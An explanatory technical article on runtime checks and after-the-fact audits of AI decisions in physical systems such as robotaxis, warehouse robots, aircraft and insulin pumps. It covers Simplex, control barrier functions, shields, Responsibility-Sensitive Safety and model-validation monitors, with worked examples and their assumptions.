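# Runtime Verification and Post-Hoc Auditing of AI Decisions in Physical Systems

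## What is checked before an AI system acts, and what is examined afterwards

When an AI system drives a car, moves a robot arm or delivers a drug, engineers can test an action before the system takes it and examine the system's records afterwards. Both practices belong to the engineering of safety-critical systems, which the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines as systems whose failure can harm their users, the public or the environment. Long-standing examples include aircraft and nuclear reactors, and newer ones include self-driving cars and insulin pumps that set their own doses.

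Manufacturers also test such systems before release, but the National Academies explain why those tests leave a gap for software that learned its behaviour from data. A model that makes no errors on its training data may still make them on new data. It should not be trusted on inputs unlike those it learned from, and current methods have trouble recognising such inputs when they arrive. A mismatch between the conditions of training or calibration and the conditions of use is called *distribution shift*. The report compares an error rate of 5 percent, which is excellent on a well-known image-recognition benchmark, with the failure rates below one in a billion that designers of critical subsystems aim for. These rates differ by more than seven orders of magnitude, though the comparison is rough, since a car sees the same pedestrian in many successive frames and one misread image need not cause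 a crash.

### One decision, from sensing to audit

A robotaxi that comes up behind a stopped delivery van can either wait or move into the next lane. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) and *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describe how Waymo's driverless taxis, which run in several US cities, make such choices. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) feed a model that merges their signals into a list of objects and their attributes. This list is the *state estimate*, the software's current picture of the world. It may differ from the world itself, for example when the van hides a cyclist riding just ahead of it. Another part of the model predicts where other road users will go and generates a trajectory, such as a path around the van. The trajectory is a *proposed action* until the car starts to follow it.

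A *runtime check* is any test of a proposed action, by software or by a person, that can stop, change or delay the action before it is executed. In Waymo's cars, a separate validation layer compares every trajectory with limits from physics and traffic law. A limit written as a rule or formula is a *specification*, and the component that applies it is the *monitor*. If a proposed lane change passes the check, the car steers, and a log of the drive remains afterwards.

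An *audit* is an examination of that record to establish what the system decided, why, and whether the decision was acceptable. At Waymo, a model called Critic searches the logs for poor driving. Engineers turn its findings into training examples of better behaviour, test the retrained driver in simulation, and deploy it after a safety review. Auditors may also use *replay*, which means running the recorded inputs through the same software to reproduce a decision, or through changed software to test an alternative.

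It is hard to judge from the company's own descriptions how independent these steps are. The validation layer is itself AI-based. The model that generates trajectories also supplies signals for validating them, and the driver and the Critic derive from the same foundation model. If that model were poor at recognising some kind of vehicle, the plan, the check and the later review might all fail for the same reason, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*.

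An insulin system runs the same loop more slowly. It has a glucose sensor worn on the body, a pump, and an algorithm that links them. The pump supplies a steady flow of background insulin (the basal rate) and larger single doses (boluses) for meals and high readings. ADCES (2026), the US association of diabetes educators, compares five such systems. In one of them, Tandem's t:slim X2, the algorithm predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and adjusts the basal rate every five minutes. The algorithm can also add a correction bolus if it predicts glucose above 180 mg/dL.

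In automated insulin delivery, the state estimate is little more than a glucose reading, its recent trend and the insulin already delivered. The proposed action is a rate or a dose. Many of the checks are simple limits. The t:slim allows one automatic correction an hour, and the twiist system never raises the basal rate above a programmed maximum. The MiniMed 780G switches to a reduced mode when it reaches its delivery limits or when the sensor appears unreliable.

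The *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), requires the controller to store the dose commands it sends and the pump's confirmations, along with malfunctions, alarms and lost connections, so that someone can audit them. All five systems in the ADCES comparison upload their data automatically, so a clinician can review past doses and, on most of the pumps, change the settings used for future ones.

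### Verification, assurance and testing

*Runtime verification* is a term from computer science. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines it as checking whether one run of a system satisfies or violates a given correctness property. A monitor reads a trace, a finite sequence of states or actions, and returns a verdict.

One proposal is for a runtime monitor to give one of three verdicts: true, false or inconclusive. Suppose the property is that a car never comes within a metre of a pedestrian. The verdict becomes permanently false the first time the car comes that close. After an hour without this happening, the verdict is still inconclusive, because the car could come too close later. Other properties can become permanently true. For example, "No dose before the pump has paired with its sensor" is permanently true once the pump has paired without giving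 an earlier dose.

Model checking, an older technique, determines whether every possible execution of a system satisfies the property, which requires a model of the system. Runtime verification checks only what the real system did, so it works on a black box. *Introduction to Runtime Verification* describes the trade-off as precise information in exchange for limited coverage. Testing before deployment also covers a limited set of executions, but engineers choose the inputs. A monitor inside the finished product receives whatever inputs occur in use, which is why Leucker and Schallhart suggest the phrase "testing forever". They also distinguish online monitoring of a live run from offline monitoring of recorded runs, so the same formula can be used in a runtime check and in an audit.

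In this original sense, runtime verification detects a violation but does not respond to it. *Runtime assurance* also allows a monitor to transfer control from an untrusted controller to a trusted one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with a case from May 2016. A student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The untrusted controller in this case was the pilot, but it could have been a neural network, because the monitor does not depend on how the primary controller works.

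That independence makes the design attractive for AI. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) state the general principle that where engineers can give only weak assurance for one component, the architecture should include another that compensates, such as a guard that performs strongly assured checks at runtime. By their account, accidents of modern aircraft trace back to faults in the safety requirements, and none has come from a failure to verify that the system met them. A runtime monitor would not correct such faults, because it enforces the requirements it is given.

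Runtime checks and after-the-fact examination both have older precedents. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed Simplex, a design in which a simple, trusted controller can take over from a complex one. Flight recorders date from the 1950s, when investigators of airliner crashes often had little evidence besides wreckage. Auto GCAS draws on both traditions, since it is required to record data about every automatic recovery.

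### What a check can return

A check has more options than yes and no. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a literature review by the head of a company in this field, lists five results. In plain words they are allow, modify, block, fall back and ask a person. One of the review's examples shows how they differ. A warehouse robot proposes to drive down an aisle at speed *v*. Its stopping distance is

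*d* = *vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *m*

where *τ* is the delay between sensing and braking, *a* the braking deceleration and *m* a safety margin. At 1.2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking of 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 metres, the robot needs 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 metres. If an obstruction leaves only 0.8 metres that the sensors can vouch for, the monitor cannot allow the command. It could modify it: at 1.0 metre per second the stopping distance is 0.76 metres, which fits. It could block the command and wait for another proposal, start a preset stop, or call an operator.

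Blocking an action can be unsafe because a moving machine keeps moving and a patient's glucose keeps changing. A block therefore usually needs a *fallback*, which is what the system does when a check fails. The experimental driving system in *AutoAgent0* (2026) brakes when no trajectory passes its check, though the paper acknowledges that braking does not carry the same assurance as a verified trajectory. In an insulin pump, the fallback is often a preset rate. Tandem Diabetes Care's *Using Personal Profiles with Control-IQ Technology* explains that after 20 minutes without sensor data, the pump returns to its programmed basal rate, up to a limit of 3 units an hour. That rate may be a sensible default, but the pump delivers it without regard to the patient's current glucose. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that one sensing or timing fault can invalidate both the permission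 to act and the assumptions behind the fallback.

When an AI system refers a decision to a person, the person can still get it wrong. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, passed a school bus that was loading students, according to preliminary information in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet reported in *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) that investigators found an error in remote assistance had let the car pass.

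A check makes an *intervention* when it blocks, changes or escalates a proposed action. A *false alarm* is an intervention against an action that would have been safe. A *missed hazard* is an unsafe action that the check allowed. The warehouse robot would produce a missed hazard if its map were out of date and showed two clear metres where there were 0.8, because the check would apply the right formula to the wrong distance. Because the machine keeps running with no sign of trouble, Or calls such a case a silent failure.

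With a given sensor and model, a more cautious threshold generally reduces missed hazards but increases false alarms. The right balance depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors, which may reopen needlessly many times so long as they never close on someone. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch Auto GCAS off. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". In 1995, researchers studied what pilots would count as interference by having them dive towards the ground and recover when they felt they had to. The resulting rule was that an automatic recovery should begin with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

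### Acting and advising

The systems discussed so far act on their own proposals, but others advise a person, who then acts. FDA classifies these two types separately for insulin. Its 2022 order covers devices that calculate a dose and command a pump to deliver it, such as Tandem's Control-IQ. Its *Classification of the Insulin Therapy Adjustment Device* (2018) covers software that recommends changes to a patient's insulin therapy, such as the DreaMed Advisor Pro. This software must not be intended for automated dosing.

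When software only gives advice, the person reading it serves as the runtime check and decides what to do. FDA lists misinterpretation of a sound recommendation as a risk of the advisory device, and it requires evidence that users understand what they read. The order does not require the log of commands and confirmations that a controller must keep, so an auditor may know what the software recommended but not what dose the patient took.

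A single product can make some decisions by itself and submit others to a person first. The t:slim insulin pump sets the basal rate by itself, but for a meal the user enters the carbohydrates and the pump suggests a bolus, which the user can override (though ADCES generally advises against it). On the MiniMed 780G, the user cannot change the suggested dose. In the widely used scale of driving automation, a Level 2 car steers and brakes while the driver must stay engaged and ready to take over, so the human check often comes only after the car has begun a movement. A Level 4 car, such as Waymo's, needs no human intervention within a defined set of conditions.

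### Time, and what nobody can undo

A steering check must finish within milliseconds. A car at 30 metres per second covers three metres in a tenth of a second, so the result of a slow check would apply to a position the car had already left. This limits which methods the check can use. Waymo, for example, finds that models that reason about images in language are too slow for real-time control. An insulin algorithm has about five minutes between adjustments, which is in principle enough time to ask a person for a finger-prick reading. Investigations take much longer. For the Austin school bus cases, Engadget's *NTSB will investigate why Waymo's robotaxis are illegally passing school buses* reported the board's estimate of 30 days for a preliminary report and 12 to 24 months for the final one.

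The early check matters because physical actions often cannot be undone. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not yet broken a rule against collisions, but no available action can prevent one. They therefore distinguish the states that satisfy the rule now from the *safe set*, the states from which some available control action can keep the system safe from then on. For a vehicle heading straight at an obstacle at distance *d*, with maximum braking *a*, the boundary is a speed of √(2*ad*). The warehouse robot, with 0.8 metres of space, would reach that boundary at 1.6 metres per second even if it reacted instantly. A monitor has to intervene while the system is still inside the safe set, because waiting for a violation would be too late.

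Insulin delivery has a similar but softer boundary, because a pump can stop delivering but cannot take back a dose. Patients treat mild low blood sugar by eating carbohydrate, and ADCES recommends only 5 to 10 grams because the algorithm will already have cut delivery. A patient who recovers may benefit tonight from an audit of last night's doses. Someone who has been struck by a car or has suffered lasting injury from an overdose can get an explanation and perhaps compensation from an audit, but the protection it offers is for other people later.

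Even that protection depends on whether the remedy works. Waymo recalled its software over the school bus problem in December, before the NTSB opened its investigation. The Austin school district said in a memo cited by Engadget that the cars were passing stopped buses again within days of the update.

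## What can be proved about a check that overrides an AI controller

Engineers cannot yet prove that a large neural network will always choose a safe trajectory or dose, but they can prove properties of a smaller component that can overrule the network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, treats this kind of enforcement as a practical complement to testing while realistic learned systems cannot yet be fully verified. Most theorems in the field have the same form: if the system starts in a safe state and certain premises hold, it never breaks the specified rule, whatever the AI controller proposes.

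### Handing control to a trusted controller

Lui Sha's Simplex design is the oldest of these schemes. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains it with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program that they have verified and a fast one that they cannot verify. They give the fast program a time limit, prevent it from adding, deleting or altering items, and check that its output is in order, which takes little time. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the items instead, so the combination sorts correctly whatever the fast program does.

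A control command is harder to check than a sorted list, because it may be impossible to tell whether the command is right. Sha therefore tests only whether the system could still recover after carrying it out. The check blocks commands that fail this test and allows the rest. The Boeing 777 follows the same principle. Its normal flight software is complex, but the aircraft should stay within the conditions that a simpler second controller, based on the 747's, can handle.

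Simplex combines an unverified controller, a trusted controller, and a decision module that chooses between them. In the version Hobbs and colleagues give as an algorithm, the decision module reads the current state and the proposed action at every control period, then uses a model of the machine to predict the next state. If the predicted state is in the safe set, the module passes the action on. Otherwise it sends the trusted controller's command.

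The warehouse robot from the previous section shows how early the switch has to come. Suppose it again travels at 1.2 m/s and brakes at 1.6 m/s², but has 0.55 metres of free space. Braking takes 0.45 metres (ignoring delays), so the robot is inside the safe set. The AI controller proposes holding this speed for another tenth of a second. That would leave only 0.43 metres for braking, and the robot would hit the obstruction at about 0.25 m/s. The decision module must therefore reject the proposal and brake now.

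The proof is by induction. The system starts in a state from which the trusted controller can keep it safe. Each accepted action leads to another such state. When the check rejects an action, the trusted controller takes over and, by assumption, keeps the system in such states. For an insulin pump, the check tests whether glucose would stay above a chosen floor if the pump delivered the proposed dose and then stopped.

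Engineers must still work out which states are safe, and *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that they have to design a new switching rule for each use. Hobbs and colleagues describe two approaches. Engineers can calculate the safe set in advance, which makes the runtime test quick, but for complicated machines the calculation is intractable or yields a set much smaller than the true one. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback at every step and check that it ends in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill. This works for more complicated machines, but the prediction becomes more sensitive to noise as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

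In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA checked the general argument with a theorem prover, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated rules. To show that a drone always obeys a safety rule, an engineer must establish three facts. First, the drone starts in a safe state that satisfies either the monitor's condition or a handover condition. Second, while the untrusted controller is flying the drone, the drone stays safe, and the handover condition holds whenever the monitor's condition fails. Third, from any state that meets the handover condition, the trusted controller keeps the drone safe for as long as it is flying the drone.

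The second fact has to allow for time that passes between the monitor's samples. In one of the NASA examples, two drones approach each other head-on, each at a speed of up to *V*, and the controlled drone dodges by accelerating sideways at *A*. It needs √(2*D*/*A*) seconds to move *D* metres to the side, and the monitor may react up to *τ* seconds late. The trusted controller must therefore take over once the distance between the drones falls to

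*D* + 2*V*(*τ* + √(2*D*/*A*))

For a required separation of 20 metres, a top speed of 15 m/s and a sideways acceleration of 2.5 m/s², this comes to 155 metres if the monitor samples every half-second and 143 metres if it samples every tenth of a second, so slower sampling makes the design more cautious.

A designer also has to decide when to return control to the AI controller. If control returns as soon as the state is acceptable, it may switch rapidly back and forth between the two controllers, which wears out actuators and jolts passengers. Auto GCAS, the fighter-jet system described earlier, avoids this by holding its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

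### Changing the action as little as possible

Another way to avoid abrupt switching is to adjust the proposed action. The simplest such filter clamps a number to a fixed range. If the limit is 3 units of insulin an hour and the algorithm proposes 4, the pump delivers 3. Mathematicians call this *projection*, which means replacing an action outside the permitted set with the nearest action inside it.

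A fixed range is too crude for a moving machine, since a speed that is harmless with ten metres of free space may cause a crash with one. The permitted set has to change with the state. A *control barrier function* provides a way to calculate it. This is a function *h* of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter accepts only actions for which

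d*h*/d*t* + *γh* ≥ 0

where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which *h* changes under the action, and *γ* is a positive number that the designer chooses. (Hobbs and colleagues allow a more general increasing function in place of *γh*.) Deep inside the safe set, *h* is large and the action may reduce it quickly. As *h* approaches zero, the permitted rate of decline also approaches zero, so the state cannot cross the boundary. Among the actions that satisfy the inequality, the filter picks the one closest to the proposed action *u*₀:

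minimise ‖*u* − *u*₀‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* + *γh* ≥ 0

For many machines the inequality is linear in *u*. The problem is then a quadratic program, and standard methods will find a solution if one exists.

For the warehouse robot, a suitable function is the free space minus the braking distance, *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*). If *u* is the robot's acceleration, with braking negative, the inequality becomes

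*u* ≤ *a*(*γh*/*v* − 1)

At 1.2 m/s with 0.8 metres free, *h* is 0.35 metres. If the AI controller proposes a constant speed and *γ* is 2 per second, the filter changes the command to gentle braking at 0.67 m/s². If *γ* is 4, the filter allows the constant speed, then brakes later and more sharply. On the boundary, where *h* is zero, the filter requires full braking for every value of *γ*.

The choice of *h* matters more than the choice of *γ*. Setting *h* to the free space *d* alone would not work, because the rate of change of *d* is the present speed, which no command can alter instantly, so the inequality would not limit the acceleration. The designer must also show that in every safe state the machine can take some action that satisfies the inequality. Otherwise, the problem the filter has to solve may have no solution. Hobbs and colleagues call finding a large enough safe set the key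 challenge of the method. When they simulated a switch and a barrier filter on the same simple vehicle, the filter acted more smoothly but kept the vehicle slightly further from the boundary.

### Shields for discrete choices

When a controller chooses from a short list, such as keeping lane, moving left or moving right, the "nearest" permitted action may not be clearly defined. A *shield* handles these cases. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a paper on checks for cloud software, describes shields as enforcing rules in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order and timing of events. "No second automatic correction dose within an hour" is a rule of this kind.

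Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of squares towards a wall. It can travel 0, 1 or 2 squares per step, and its speed can change by at most 1 each step. The robot is moving at speed 1 with two free squares ahead, and the AI controller proposes speed 2. That move would end on the last free square, but the robot could then slow only to speed 1, so it would hit the wall on the next step.

To build a shield for this robot, a program lists every combination of position and speed and deletes those that are collisions. It then deletes any state in which every available choice leads to a deleted state, and repeats this step until there are no more states to delete. The remaining states are the safe set. At runtime, the shield permits only choices that keep the robot in the safe set, which here are speeds 0 and 1. If people or other vehicles can also move, a choice counts as safe only if it keeps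 the robot in the safe set for every move the model allows them to make.

Engineers can also apply a shield while a system learns by trial and error, so that it never carries out forbidden actions. The main limit is the number of possible states, since ten variables with ten values each already give ten billion combinations. The designer therefore usually has to work with a simplified model of the world, and the guarantee holds for the real machine only if that model includes everything the machine can do.

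### A safe following distance and the physics behind it

Other drivers make the safe set harder to define for a car. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) rule out absolute safety because a car surrounded by traffic cannot stop its neighbours from swerving into it, and it could always avoid that position only by staying parked. With their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which they developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, they aim instead for a car that never causes a collision and allows for reasonable mistakes by others.

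The first RSS rule is not to hit someone from behind. If the following car travels at *v*₁ and the leading car at *v*₂, the minimum gap is

*d* = *v*₁*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*₁ + *aρ*)²/(2*b*₁) − *v*₂²/(2*b*₂)

or zero if this is negative. Here *ρ* is the follower's response time and *a* is the most it might accelerate before it responds. The follower then brakes by at least *b*₁, and the formula assumes that the leader brakes by at most *b*₂.

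If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the follower accelerates at 3 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, it covers 15.4 metres and reaches 31.5 m/s before it brakes. Braking at 4 m/s² or more, it then needs up to 124 metres to stop. The leader, braking at 8 m/s² or less, needs at least 56 metres. The minimum gap is therefore about 83 metres.

If the follower can brake at 6 m/s², the gap falls to about 42 metres. The only change is in the braking figure, which the designer supplied. Suppose the software assumes 6 m/s² but worn tyres on a wet road deliver only 4 m/s². If the follower keeps its 42-metre gap and the leader makes an emergency stop, the follower hits it at about 18 m/s (65 km/h), even though the check was satisfied until the leader braked.

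Given the right numbers, the proof is another induction. A collision can happen only after the gap has fallen below *d*. When it does, the follower must begin its "proper response", limiting its acceleration during the response time and then braking. The formula for *d* ensures that this response ends without a collision, either because the gap becomes safe again or because the follower has stopped. The same argument applies the next time the gap falls below *d*. In heavy traffic, the car calculates a limit for each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest one. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method's logic, describes the benefit as turning a problem about future safety into a condition the car can check now.

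RSS also fits into Simplex. In *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), a violation of the distance condition triggers the switch, and the proper response is the fallback. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally proves the distance rules for cars travelling in the same direction and in opposite directions.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula can still miss a collision because it compares only where the two vehicles stop. The problem arises when the follower has the better brakes, a case outside the original proof. For example, a car at 30 m/s may be following a lorry at 20 m/s. If the car brakes at 8 m/s² and the lorry at 3 m/s², and the car takes half a second to respond without accelerating, the formula gives a minimum gap of 4.6 metres, the difference between their stopping distances.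 But the car gains 18.6 metres on the lorry before their speeds match, so with any smaller gap it would hit the lorry while both were moving. Koopman and colleagues add a second condition for such cases.

### Newer designs

Simplex normally requires a fallback controller that has been verified beforehand, but there is no direct method for building one for machines with nonlinear dynamics. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. At each step, an unverified backup controller, which may be a neural network, produces a sequence of commands. The sequence starts with the AI controller's proposed action and should end with a command that the system can safely repeat forever, such as staying parked at the side of the road.

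The decision module simulates the sequence. If every resulting state is acceptable, it stores the sequence and carries out the first command. If the sequence fails, or the calculation takes too long, the module continues with the last sequence that passed. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever either controller does, provided that it starts with a safe sequence and the module never accepts an unsafe one. They applied the design to 15 simulated F-16s, which sometimes collided when their neural networks flew them without the module.

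By a second theorem, the AI controller keeps full control if its commands always leave a safe sequence of actions available, the backup controller always finds a safe sequence when one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe sequence. Real planners and simulators only approximate the last two conditions, so in practice the design may override some safe actions.

*A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* keeps the verified fallback and automates the switching rule. A barrier certificate resembles a control barrier function, but it proves that one particular controller keeps the system within the safe region. The method derives a quick switching test from the certificate, using a Taylor expansion to estimate how a quantity will change over a short time. It also works with an approximate model if engineers can bound the model's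 error. The paper's tests used simulated microgrids (small local power networks) under neural controllers. When a controller was unsafe, the switch came on average only a few control periods before a violation would have occurred.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) challenges another old restriction. According to the paper, safety standards do not let a trusted safety layer use information from a learned component that cannot be verified. An earlier design, *Perception simplex*, followed this rule. It paired a car's learned software with a conventional lidar detector that provably finds any obstacle above a minimum height, which increases with distance. From this, engineers can calculate a speed below which the car can always stop for such an obstacle. But the safety layer had no lane information, so it could stop the car for a harmless obstacle in the next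 lane.

*Synergistic Simplex* lets the safety layer use the learned lane detector to decide how to respond to an obstacle. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, eases off the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores the rest. The proof represents the software as a network of components, with arrows showing how faults can spread. The safety layer may use a learned output if no path of arrows connects its source with the learned obstacle detector, in either direction. Under this rule, a fault in the obstacle detector alone cannot cause a crash. The design forbids outputs from components that feed the obstacle detector, because one fault there could corrupt the output of both the detector and its check.

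The weak point is the independence of the lane and obstacle estimates. In the experiments, both came from the same end-to-end driving model and the same sensors, so a shared fault could spoil both. The theorem applies only when the lane estimate is right. When both estimates are wrong, the risk under the paper's formulas is higher than with the earlier design but lower than with no safety layer. If each fault had a 50 percent chance of spreading along each arrow, for example, the chance of failure would be 50 percent with the earlier design, 62.5 percent with the new one and 75 percent with no safety layer.

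If a car misjudges its lane, the new safety layer could dismiss a parked car straight ahead, for which the earlier design would have braked. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car that misjudges its lane is in danger anyway, much as a car with failed brakes would be. That is true of the danger of drifting into oncoming traffic, but it doesn't account for the added risk of hitting the parked car.

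### The charge of over-caution

The best argument for provable filters is that the alternative, statistical evidence, requires so much data. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that showing statistically that a car causes fewer than one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and a change to the planning software would mean starting again. A proof about a filter does not depend on the AI controller, so it remains valid when the manufacturer retrains the controller and gets no harder as the network grows.

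Critics answer that such filters achieve safety through needless stops and large gaps. A filter that rejected every new action could satisfy a safety theorem, as Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge, so a proof of safety does not show that anyone would want to use the machine. Much of the caution comes from worst-case assumptions. If an RSS car assumed that the vehicle ahead could stop instantly, the 83-metre gap in the earlier example would grow to 139 metres, and other drivers would keep moving into it. Koopman and colleagues similarly argue that if a car always kept a following distance long enough for an icy hill, people would be unlikely to want to use it on flat, dry roads.

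Their remedy is to divide driving into many narrow sets of conditions, such as dry and level or wet and steep, and to prove a separate rule for each. The car can then follow more closely when conditions are good, but it may not correctly recognise the conditions it is in. *Synergistic Simplex* makes a comparable trade. Its car completed seven of ten simulated drives past an obstacle in a neighbouring lane, compared with one in ten for the earlier system, but relied on its lane detector to do so. Auto GCAS lets the pilot choose between a normal setting and one that reduces the safety buffer for low flying but gives less protection.

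The criticism of over-caution therefore applies to some filters, but not to the approach as a whole. A filter can intervene much less if it has better information about the road, the brakes or the patient. However, each reduction in its safety margin requires either a more accurate calculation or another assumption that might fail.

### What every proof takes for granted

All of these designs need enough time for the monitor to sample, calculate and act, and for the fallback to work. Even Black-Box Simplex, with its stored plan, needs a decision module that runs on schedule. Sha adds that faults in the complex software must not corrupt the trusted part. Mehmood and colleagues suggest separate hardware, so that the monitor keeps running if the AI controller crashes.

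The proofs also need *a sound fallback*. A parked car can usually stay parked, but an insulin pump has no state that stays safe indefinitely. Stopping delivery protects against low glucose for a while, but a person with type 1 diabetes becomes dangerously ill if they go too long without insulin. Black-Box Simplex requires a last command that is safe to repeat forever, so it would need a different definition of safety for such a patient. A second copy of the same software is not a sound fallback either. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, experience from nuclear plants shows that systematic software faults affect every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs.

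Two sound fallbacks can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace at once. If separate monitors guard the two limits, the aircraft may have to cross the airspace boundary to clear the ground. Proving each monitor sound on its own does not show that the aircraft can obey both. RSS avoids this problem in its simplest setting because its limits all restrict acceleration, so obeying the strictest one satisfies the rest.

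The third premise is *a correct model*. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees become invalid when the real system departs significantly from its equations. This can happen when brakes overheat, tyres wear, or exercise or illness changes a patient's response to insulin. Engineers can allow for disturbances by requiring the barrier inequality to hold for every disturbance up to a stated size, but the guarantee does not cover larger ones. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure may change how a machine moves so much that the original Simplex design no longer works, and they propose a version that handles both software and hardware failures. The model also has to include the right events. The proof by Bansal and colleagues assumes that obstacles stand still and extends to those moving away from the car, but it does not cover a pedestrian stepping into the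 road.

Finally, the monitor must have *a known state* to work from, or at least a reliable bound on the error in its estimate. For the robot, that state is its free space; for the car, its speed and gap; and for the pump, the patient's glucose. Bansal and colleagues assume that every sensor works. The designers of Auto GCAS had to plan for sensor failure, because a failed navigation unit could have made the system roll a healthy aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

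## How a running system can tell that its safety guarantee no longer holds

A safety proof relies on assumptions, such as how strong a car's brakes are or how a patient responds to insulin. These assumptions can become false after release, but software can test many of them while the machine runs. A failed test shows that the proof no longer applies, which may be reason enough to start the fallback even though the failure does not show that the machine is in danger.

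### Comparing what happened with what the model allows

The most direct test compares the machine's motion with the motion that the proof assumed. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive such a test from the verified model itself. Their running example is a water tank that must never overflow. The tank holds *x* litres and has room for *m*. A controller sets the flow *f*, anywhere from −1 (draining) to 1 litre per second, and runs again within *ε* seconds. The tank cannot overflow before the next run if

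*f* ≤ (*m* − *x*)/*ε*

Using a theorem prover, Mitsch and Platzer show that every controller that obeys this limit keeps the level between 0 and *m*, provided that the tank behaves like the model. ModelPlex then turns the model into arithmetic on two successive samples. If the level was *x*₀ at the last sample and is *x*₁ now, *t* seconds later, the test is

−1 ≤ *f* ≤ (*m* − *x*₀)/*ε*, *x*₁ = *x*₀ + *ft*, 0 ≤ *t* ≤ *ε*

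and neither level may be negative. Suppose a 10-litre tank holds 8 litres, the controller runs every two seconds, and it sets an inflow of 0.5 litres per second. The model predicts 9 litres at the next sample. If the sensor reads 9.6, the tank has not overflowed, but water has come from somewhere that the model does not include, perhaps a faulty valve. The proof no longer covers this tank. The theorem prover does the hard work in advance, so at runtime the software only has to substitute numbers into the formula.

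A monitor that waited for an overflow would react too late, so ModelPlex generates three monitors that act earlier. The *model monitor* checks successive samples against the model. The *controller monitor* checks each command before it reaches the valves and replaces a forbidden one with a default that the proof covers, much as Simplex does. The *prediction monitor* checks whether a command would still be safe if the tank deviated from the model by up to a stated amount before the next sample.

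The prediction monitor is necessary because software can discard a bad command but cannot take back water that has already entered the tank. Its guarantee depends on a stated bound on how far the real tank can depart from the model. Without that bound, the model monitor will still detect a departure at the next sample, but the fallback is no longer guaranteed to keep the tank safe.

Real sensors are never exact, so a test that required readings to match the model exactly would fail constantly. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, instead test whether any true value within the sensor's error could explain the readings. Suppose an aircraft measures a neighbour's speed with an error of up to 0.1 units, and the model assumes that this speed is constant. Two consecutive readings may then differ by up to 0.2. If the readings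 climb from 0.50 to 0.65 to 0.80, each consecutive pair passes the test.

A monitor that keeps past readings detects the drift. The first reading puts the true speed between 0.40 and 0.60, the second narrows this to between 0.55 and 0.60, and the third puts it at 0.70 or higher, so no constant speed fits all three. This method still depends on every sensor's error staying within its specification.

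*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) examines how often Autoware, an open-source driving system, stays inside a verified model. The model describes a vehicle steering towards a point on its planned path, and the proof concerns whether the vehicle arrives close to that point at about the right speed. Ishii checked whether the proof's conditions held in logs of more than 2,600 stretches of driving in a simple simulator and about 2,000 in one with a physics engine.

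With a tolerance of 0.2 metres and 0.8 m/s, all the conditions held in 84 percent of stretches in the simple simulator and 77 percent in the detailed one, so the proof did not apply to roughly a fifth of fairly ordinary simulated driving. Whenever the conditions held, the car reached its target within the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 centimetres, the shares fell to 64 and 44 percent. These figures exclude driving tasks that failed, and they cover only how accurately the car follows a path, not whether it avoids collisions.

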